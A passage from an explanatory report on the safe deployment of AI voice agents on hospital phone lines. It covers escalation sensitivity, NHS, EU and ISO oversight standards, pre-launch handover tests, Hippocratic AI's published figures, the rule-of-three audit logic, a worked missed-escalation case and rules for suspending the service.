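Staffing is one example. Suppose the clinical lead decides that no more than 3% of transferred callers may wait over five minutes. At the example line's average load, about 8% would wait that long with nine nurses, so the line needs ten.

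The required sensitivity depends on the kind of line as well as the accepted risk. Suppose the lead accepts one missed escalation for every 1,000 calls the agent keeps. On the example line, where 100 of 10,000 callers need a human, the agent keeps about 9,600 calls and can miss at most nine escalations. It must therefore catch 91 of the 100, a sensitivity of 91%. On an oncology line where 500 of 10,000 callers need a human, the agent would keep about 9,200 calls and could again miss at most nine, so it would have to catch 491 of the 500, or 98%. A single national sensitivity figure could therefore be too lax for one hospital and needlessly strict for another.

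The type of transfer follows in the same way, from what could happen to the patient during the wait.

### More specific laws and guidance

England comes closest to requiring this kind of assessment. Two NHS standards cover clinical risk in health software. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers, and DCB0160 applies to the organizations that deploy and use their products. Both require a clinical safety officer who is a registered clinician, a hazard log, and a written safety case explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable.

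For a voice agent, one entry in the log might be "patient describes chest pain in unfamiliar words, and the agent books a routine visit". The entry would list the possible harm, its likelihood, the controls and the person responsible for them. The two NHS standards don't set a response time for nurses either, but they put a clinician in charge of the process for setting one. A hospital outside England could copy this method without adopting anything else from the NHS.

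The EU's AI Act is binding law, and Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it in a safe state. On a phone line, the stop control has to move current callers to the fallback service, because a dead connection is not a safe state. Article 26 requires organizations using a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

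Under the EU AI Act, whether a voice agent is high-risk depends on its purpose. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, and AI in certain regulated medical devices also qualifies. An agent that only books appointments probably doesn't. Under a 2026 amendment, the duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A hospital that signs a five-year contract now should make the vendor responsible for meeting these duties on time.

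ISO/IEC TS 8200 (2024) gives more specific guidance on the controllability of automated AI systems, including how control passes from the system to a person or another system and what happens if that transfer is uncertain. It applies directly to the seconds when a nurse's phone is ringing and the agent is still responsible for the patient. A companion document on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105, was still in draft in 2025.

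The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025. It covers governance, privacy, monitoring, staff training and the reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, but California's AB 3030 already requires providers to give patients instructions for reaching a human.

### Do such standards produce more than paperwork?

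Critics of management standards argue that organizations can satisfy them by writing documents without changing how they work. ISO/IEC 42001 gives this argument some support. It defines effectiveness as the extent to which an organization carried out its planned activities and achieved its planned results, so a hospital that planned little can still be effective by that definition. The introduction also says only that conforming organizations can generate evidence of their responsibility and accountability, and a hospital can have plenty of that evidence even if its nurses leave calls unanswered.

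Some of the failures described earlier fit the critics' view. The Veterans Crisis Line's contract set a call quota for a backup center that took almost no calls, and three reviewers had checked the upgrade procedure that contributed to the Optus outage. More such documents would probably not have prevented either failure.

Supporters reply that written duties make people take responsibility and leave records that others can check. The crisis line example also supports their argument. A list of duties with an owner for each would have given somebody a reason to set a time limit for the backup centers and to find the voicemail system that one center's staff didn't know about. Inspectors could later expose the payments for unused backup because they had a contract, invoices and call counts to compare.

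Because of missing records, the Tele-HF trial couldn't determine why monitoring failed to help. Its protocol required the heart clinics to document their responses to patients' reports, but they didn't do so systematically.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that people who deal with AI incidents also stressed the need for clear responsibilities across vendors and partners and for access to useful evidence. They were speaking at NIST's May 2026 workshop, which had more than 400 participants, and warned that failures of AI agents may unfold faster than people can react. This is informed opinion and doesn't show that better-documented organizations have fewer incidents.

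These cases can settle the dispute only in part, because none of them tests the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001 and humans staffed the phone lines. They suggest that a duty achieves little until someone compares it with what happened on the phones. A hospital can therefore require, for each duty, at least one record from someone other than the duty's owner, such as a carrier's log or a patient's account of the call.

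If nurses spent an extra 30 seconds documenting each of 392 daily transfers, it would take more than three hours of nursing time a day, and callers would wait longer. The phone system should record times automatically, so that nurses only have to enter what they decided.

Certification can also lead a hospital to check its vendor's agent less carefully, even though the auditor may never have listened to a call. Preparing for an audit can still be useful if it reveals that two departments each thought the other was responsible for the off switch. A hospital can get most of that benefit without paying for a certificate by asking the night supervisor to turn the agent off and timing how long it takes.

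## Testing the handover before launch and auditing it afterwards

The hospital needs to know whether the agent recognizes callers who need a person, whether those callers reach one, and how quickly a supervisor can turn the agent off. Tests before launch can find common failures, but finding rare ones requires audits of real calls. Most of the published evidence comes from Hippocratic AI, which evaluated its own product. The sample sizes and stopping rules below are calculations or suggestions for a clinical lead to adjust.

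### Seven tests, from a script to real patients

Before test calls begin, clinicians should write down which failures would block the launch. *Voice-first generative artificial intelligence in healthcare requires end-to-end patient-safety validation* (Hussein, 2026) proposes safety requirements that good results elsewhere can't offset. In its hypothetical example, an agent phones Somali-speaking patients after surgery, and one missed red flag could stop the launch even if the agent does well on average. Nobody has tested this framework, but the principle suits a phone line, where an agent that ignores a caller's stroke symptoms is unsafe even if it handles a thousand parking questions well.

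Scripted red-flag calls come first because software can place them cheaply overnight. Each red flag needs several scripts, in which the patient names the symptom, describes it in everyday words, denies having it or mentions an episode from years ago. Some scripts should place the symptom inside an administrative call such as a refill request, a combination that Vatanparvar and colleagues also flagged in the instructions for their scoring models. Because its replies vary, the agent may pass a script once and fail it the next time. If it fails a script 5% of the time, one run has a 5% chance of revealing the problem, while 60 runs have about a 95% chance.

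In the second test, clinicians phone the agent and play patients. Each clinician gets a condition and a manner, and improvises the rest. One might play a man with a blood clot who only wants to know when he can drive. Software can also play patients, but in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a study of an automated safety test, clinicians gave the simulated users mixed ratings for realism. The software's scores agreed closely with the clinicians' scores, so the study better supports using software to grade calls than to play patients.

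Acted calls may still be too easy. Michael and colleagues found that three models were about 8 percentage points less accurate (interval about 1 to 16) at detecting frustration in real patients than in actors, even when the replies were of similar length. Only 13% of utterances in the full set of acted recordings had one or two words, a much smaller share than on the real calls, so the clinicians should give plenty of one-word answers.

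The third test repeats the scripts with a television playing, over a weak cell connection, and with speakers who share the accents of the hospital's patients. Since the words stay the same, testers can attribute a clear rise in misses to the sound.

In the fourth, the caller changes the subject. Ellis, Hazel and colleagues (2026), in *When Patients Cut In*, simulated calls to patients who had had cataract surgery. The patient asked about sensitivity to light, and the agent began an answer that included advice on when to seek help. When the patient cut in with a new topic, each of the four language models tested failed to give the full advice in every one of 30 trials. Without the interruption, three models never failed and the other failed 4 times in 30.

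This was a worst case. In 35 real calls, only three of the 27 interruptions found at important moments were of this competitive kind. The test also used transcripts, with the models' slower reasoning modes turned off. But the failure is easy to miss, because the agent answers the new question well. Testers should interrupt every piece of safety advice and check that the agent comes back to it.

The fifth test covers unanswered transfers. Colleagues playing the nurse let the phone ring, decline the call, send it to voicemail, or pick up and hang up. The agent passes only if the test caller reaches another person or gets the right emergency advice within the time limit. Some of these calls should take place at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, using the real rota.

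The sixth test is a live outage drill. On a quiet morning, engineers disconnect the language model while test callers are on the line, including one who has just mentioned chest pressure. Observers time how long she waits for the emergency advice and for a nurse. Software can place another hundred calls at once to test whether the fallback menu and phone lines can handle the load.

The last test is a limited launch with real patients. Included Health, an American healthcare company, gave a text-based assistant to half its patients from June to August 2025. According to Included Health, clinicians reviewed every clinical conversation daily for seven weeks and rated 96% of the responses they reviewed as accurate. A voice agent could start much smaller, with 200 calls a day when nurses are free. At four minutes a call, listening to all of them would take clinicians about 13 hours a day.

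The hospital should write its stopping rules before the first call, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. One rule could pause the launch after the first missed red flag until the clinical lead knows the cause. Another could reduce the number of calls the agent takes the next day if reviewers fall behind. If misses cluster among speakers of one language, staff could take all calls in that language.

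### What Hippocratic AI has published

Mukherjee and colleagues describe 306,965 test interactions judged by 6,527 US clinicians (6,294 nurses and 233 physicians). The clinicians talked to the agent and flagged anything unsafe. The company's nurses then checked the flags, and physicians decided the difficult cases. Over four versions of the system, the share of advice that was correct rose from about 80% to 99.58%, and the share that risked severe harm fell from 0.33% to zero.

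Few tests of medical AI are nearly this large, and this one covered whole conversations rather than exam questions. But the nurses and physicians in the later stages reviewed only flagged concerns, so any error the first clinician missed would count as correct advice. The callers were also clinicians, who may describe symptoms more clearly than patients do. The main result covers the agent's advice, not how often it failed to hand over a call.

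The company's accounts differ in places. Bhimani (2025), the company's chief medical officer, reports 307,038 calls and 6,234 clinicians in *Real World Evaluation of Large Language Models in Healthcare (RWE-LLM)*. Bhimani reports that 96.79% of advice from Polaris 1.0, the first version of the system, was correct, while the later paper reports 93.23%. Rescoring could explain the gap, but a buyer should ask the company about it.

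In June 2025, the agent escalated 3.40% of connected real-world calls, counting both immediate transfers and calls that needed review within 24 hours. By August, the rate had fallen to 0.77%, and immediate transfers had fallen from 1.22% to 0.26%.

A fall like this can mean fewer false alarms or more misses. Suppose 700 of every 100,000 callers need a human. The table shows invented breakdowns that fit the published totals.

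| Per 100,000 connected calls | June | August, if false alarms fell | August, if misses rose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated | 3,400 | 770 | 770 |
| Escalated and needed a human | 690 | 685 | 500 |
| Escalated unnecessarily | 2,710 | 85 | 270 |
| Missed | 10 | 15 | 200 |

The company would report 0.77% in both cases. The rate could also fall without any change in the agent's judgment if more of the August calls were simple reminders. The Duke pilot's drop in calls to nurses is ambiguous in the same way.

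Mukherjee and colleagues favor the first explanation, saying that specialized models now ask follow-up questions, which reduces over-escalation while preserving safety. The share of calls with an error fell from 0.5% to 0.1% over the same period, and the company classed all the remaining errors as harmless. These figures support their view only if reviewers looked for misses among the calls that the agent closed by itself.

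The company also reports that the escalation error rate fell from 0.32% to 0.07%, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all connected calls or of escalations. If it is a share of all connected calls, there are 700 errors per million calls, or about one for every eleven escalations. The previous version would have had almost the same ratio of errors to escalations, so errors would have fallen only in proportion to escalations. If the rate is a share of escalations, there are about five errors per million calls.

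The figure's meaning also depends on whether the errors were missed escalations or unneeded transfers. If it is a share of all calls and every error was a missed escalation, about 8% of the callers who needed a human didn't get one. If every error was an unneeded transfer, still as a share of all calls, everyone who needed a human got one and 91% of the agent's escalations were justified.

Another figure in the paper makes it less likely that the denominator is all calls. On the same measure, the company's main model has an error rate of 7.4% without its supporting models. If that were a share of all calls, it would be nearly ten times the share that the full system escalates. The main model would have to over-escalate constantly, unless the error rates come from a selected set of calls. Buyers should ask for the numerator, the denominator and how the company chose the calls.

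The company's description of its safety reviews doesn't make clear whether they would catch missed escalations. Reviewers examine transcripts, escalation logs, incident reports and confirmed safety events, but the logs and reports mostly cover calls that someone has already noticed. The company rechecked a random 2.5% of calls for the form-filling audit, but it gives no such figure for these reviews. Automated raters score every call for qualities such as tone, coherence and adherence to policy, but the company doesn't specifically list missed escalations among the things they check.

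A search found no independent evaluation of the agent. Telecare Aware, a trade blog, relays a complaint by the writer Thomas Dinsmore that nobody had benchmarked the company's accuracy claims externally, and that independent benchmarks are impossible with a proprietary model. The second claim is too strong, because outside researchers have tested ChatGPT Health, which is also proprietary. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes their safety test, which was published within two months of the product's launch. They could test it because it was open to the public. A hospital that uses a voice agent could give researchers similar access by letting them phone the agent.

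The published escalation figures also describe an old version, Polaris 4. Hippocratic AI (2026) announced Polaris 5.0 in April, and *Hippocratic AI Unveils Polaris 6 Ultra to Deliver Real-Time Bedside Intuition* (Pennic, 2026) reported the next generation in November. A hospital signing a contract now needs results for the version it will receive.

### Why misses stay hidden, and the rule of three

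A missed escalation looks like a success in the call log, and the patient may not know that they should have spoken to a nurse. An unneeded transfer reaches a nurse, who may complain about it. Staff complaints therefore push the hospital towards fewer transfers, even if the agent is already failing to transfer patients who need a nurse. Only a review of calls that ended without a transfer can reveal those missed escalations.

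A clean review is less reassuring than it looks. If the agent misses a proportion *p* of calls, the chance of finding no misses in *n* random calls is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is close to *e*^(−*np*). This equals 5% when *np* is about 3. After a review with no misses, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below

3 ÷ *n*

By the rule of three, finding no misses in 3,000 calls still allows a true miss rate of up to about 0.1%. At that rate, the line with 10,000 calls a day would miss nearly ten callers a day, or about a tenth of those who need a human. Listening to 3,000 calls takes about 200 hours.

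The example agent misses 5 of the 9,608 calls it keeps each day. A random review of 3,000 of those calls would find no misses about 21% of the time, so a hospital could conclude that the agent misses nobody. If the review finds one miss, the upper limit rises to about 0.16%. The rule also assumes that the reviewers recognize every miss they hear.

The same applies to Hippocratic AI's finding of zero severe harm. If the last of the four versions took a quarter of the test calls, or about 77,000, the true rate of severe harm could be as high as 0.004%. At that rate, the 10 million real calls that the company reports would include about 390 cases.

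### Reviewing the riskier calls

One reviewer can listen to about 100 calls a day. The example line has 9,608 closed calls a day, including five misses, so a reviewer who chooses calls at random will find a miss about once every 19 days. If a screening program marks 480 of those calls as risky, including three of the five misses, a reviewer who takes 80 calls from the risky group and 20 from the rest will find a miss about every two days.

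Useful warning signs include a symptom mentioned during an administrative call, a low recognition score, a sudden hang-up and a second call within two days. Michael and colleagues chose calls for their study by looking for low satisfaction ratings and patients who said they didn't want an automated clinician.

The screening program should use the recordings where it can, and reviewers should listen to them too. When two of the models in that study worked from transcripts, 13.0% of the replies they marked as clearly not frustrated were in fact frustrated, compared with 6.9% when they worked from audio. The rates on an ordinary line would differ because of how the researchers chose their calls.

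The 20 ordinary calls a day are still needed because the program will overlook some misses, but they give a weak estimate of the miss rate. After 30 days with no misses among 600 ordinary calls, the rate in that group could still be 0.5% by the rule of three. A hospital therefore needs to review the risky calls to find failures it can fix, and a large random sample every few months to estimate the overall rate.

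Emergency department records can help identify more calls to review. Suppose 40 of the day's closed calls came from people who visited an emergency department within three days, including two of the five missed callers. A reviewer could listen to all 40 in under three hours and would find both. If the reviewer listened to 40 random calls a day instead, finding one miss would take about seven weeks.

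Such a match alone can't show that the agent was wrong, because the visit may be unrelated to the call. Matching also misses patients who went to another hospital, recovered or died at home. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) shows how little coded records can reveal. Medication changed within three months after 30.8% of reviews coded as finding a problem and 30.2% of those coded as finding none, so the researchers had a clinician assess each case.

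Reviewers make mistakes too. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) tested an AI agent that assesses readings from patients monitored at home. In 17 cases, the agent rated the patient at least two levels more urgent than most of the human raters had. Two physicians independently reviewed those cases and upheld the agent's decision in 88% to 94% of them. These were only the most extreme disagreements, but they suggest that a hospital should get a second opinion before it counts a transfer as unnecessary.

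### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it | What can make it misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Missed escalations | Misses per 1,000 calls the agent closed, from a random sample | Reviewers who read only the transcripts |
| Over-escalation | Share of transfers that two clinicians judge unneeded | Judging by what the nurse learned later |
| Time to a human | Minutes from the decision to hand over until a person speaks, including the slowest 5% | Leaving out callers who hung up |
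| Failed transfers | Share of attempts in which the patient and a human never spoke | Counting voicemail as an answer |
| Callbacks kept | Share of promised callbacks in which staff reached the patient on time | Counting attempts |
| Requests refused | Share of callers who asked for a person and got no offer of one | Requests that the recognizer misheard |

The last measure differs from the one vendors tend to publish, which is how many patients refuse to engage with the agent. Mukherjee and colleagues report that fewer than 3% of patients refused at WellSpan Health, a Pennsylvania health system. That figure doesn't show how many patients asked for a person or how many of them reached one.

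The hospital should split every measure by language and age, since an average can hide poor results for one group. If 5% of callers speak a language other than English, a random sample of 3,000 calls would include only about 150 of theirs. Even if reviewers found no misses in those 150 calls, the true miss rate for that group could still be as high as 2%. Reviewers therefore need to sample extra calls from small groups.

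### One missed escalation, from discovery to rule change

Suppose a 58-year-old woman phones on Monday to order a reliever inhaler. "I'm getting through them," she says. "Had to stop halfway up the stairs." The agent orders the inhaler and ends the call. On Wednesday, she goes to the emergency department with a severe asthma attack.

On Thursday, her call goes on a reviewer's list because it was matched with emergency records. The reviewer thinks a nurse should have spoken to her. A second clinician then listens to the call among several ordinary ones, without learning the outcome, because knowing how a case ended makes the warning signs look more obvious. The second clinician agrees with the reviewer.

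The clinical lead has a pharmacist take all requests for reliever inhalers from that afternoon, before anyone knows the cause. A doctor tells the patient what went wrong. Engineers save the recording, the transcript, the risk scores and the exact versions of the model and its instructions. Reviewers go through the 240 inhaler orders from the past month and find nine more callers who mentioned breathlessness. Nurses phone all nine, and two need to see a doctor that day.

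The investigation finds that the speech recognizer transcribed every word correctly. The fixed rules checked for "can't breathe", which she never said. The monitoring model rated the call as low risk because it had no access to her record, which showed three inhalers in six weeks. The talking model asked only which pharmacy she used. These failures all resulted from the hospital's decision to treat inhaler orders as administrative.

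Under the new rule, the agent asks anyone who orders a reliever inhaler how often they used it in the past day and whether they are breathless now. It transfers the call to a nurse if either answer is worrying or unclear, or if this is the caller's third inhaler request in six weeks. Testers replay the original call, run ten reworded versions 60 times each, and apply the rule to old inhaler calls to count the extra transfers. If the rule adds two transfers a day, the nurses can handle them.

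The agent then takes inhaler orders again, and for a month reviewers listen to every one of these calls, about eight a day. The woman's call, with her identity removed, becomes a permanent test script that any later model has to pass. The vendor should also warn its other customers, whose agents may have the same gap.

### What should suspend the service

The example agent misses five callers a day, so suspending the service after every miss would close it daily. Suspension also harms patients, because thousands of callers then need another route. Poursoltan and colleagues list responses for AI in routine use, including more oversight, a narrower scope, a pause and permanent removal. A hospital can decide in advance which events lead to which response.

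| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| The agent misses a red flag, and nobody can explain why by the end of the day | Suspend clinical calls of that type |
| The same kind of miss recurs after a fix | Suspend that type until a clinician from outside the project has reviewed the fix |
| Misses in one language or age group exceed the limit | Staff take that group's calls |
| Urgent transfers fail, and the backup route fails too | Suspend all clinical calls |
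| Recordings or event logs are missing for a whole day | Suspend clinical calls until logging works |
| The vendor changes the model without notice | Suspend the agent until the handover tests pass |

The list should include missing logs even when no patient has been harmed, because without logs the hospital can't review calls for misses. If the same kind of miss happens again after a second fix, the hospital should permanently stop sending those calls to the agent.
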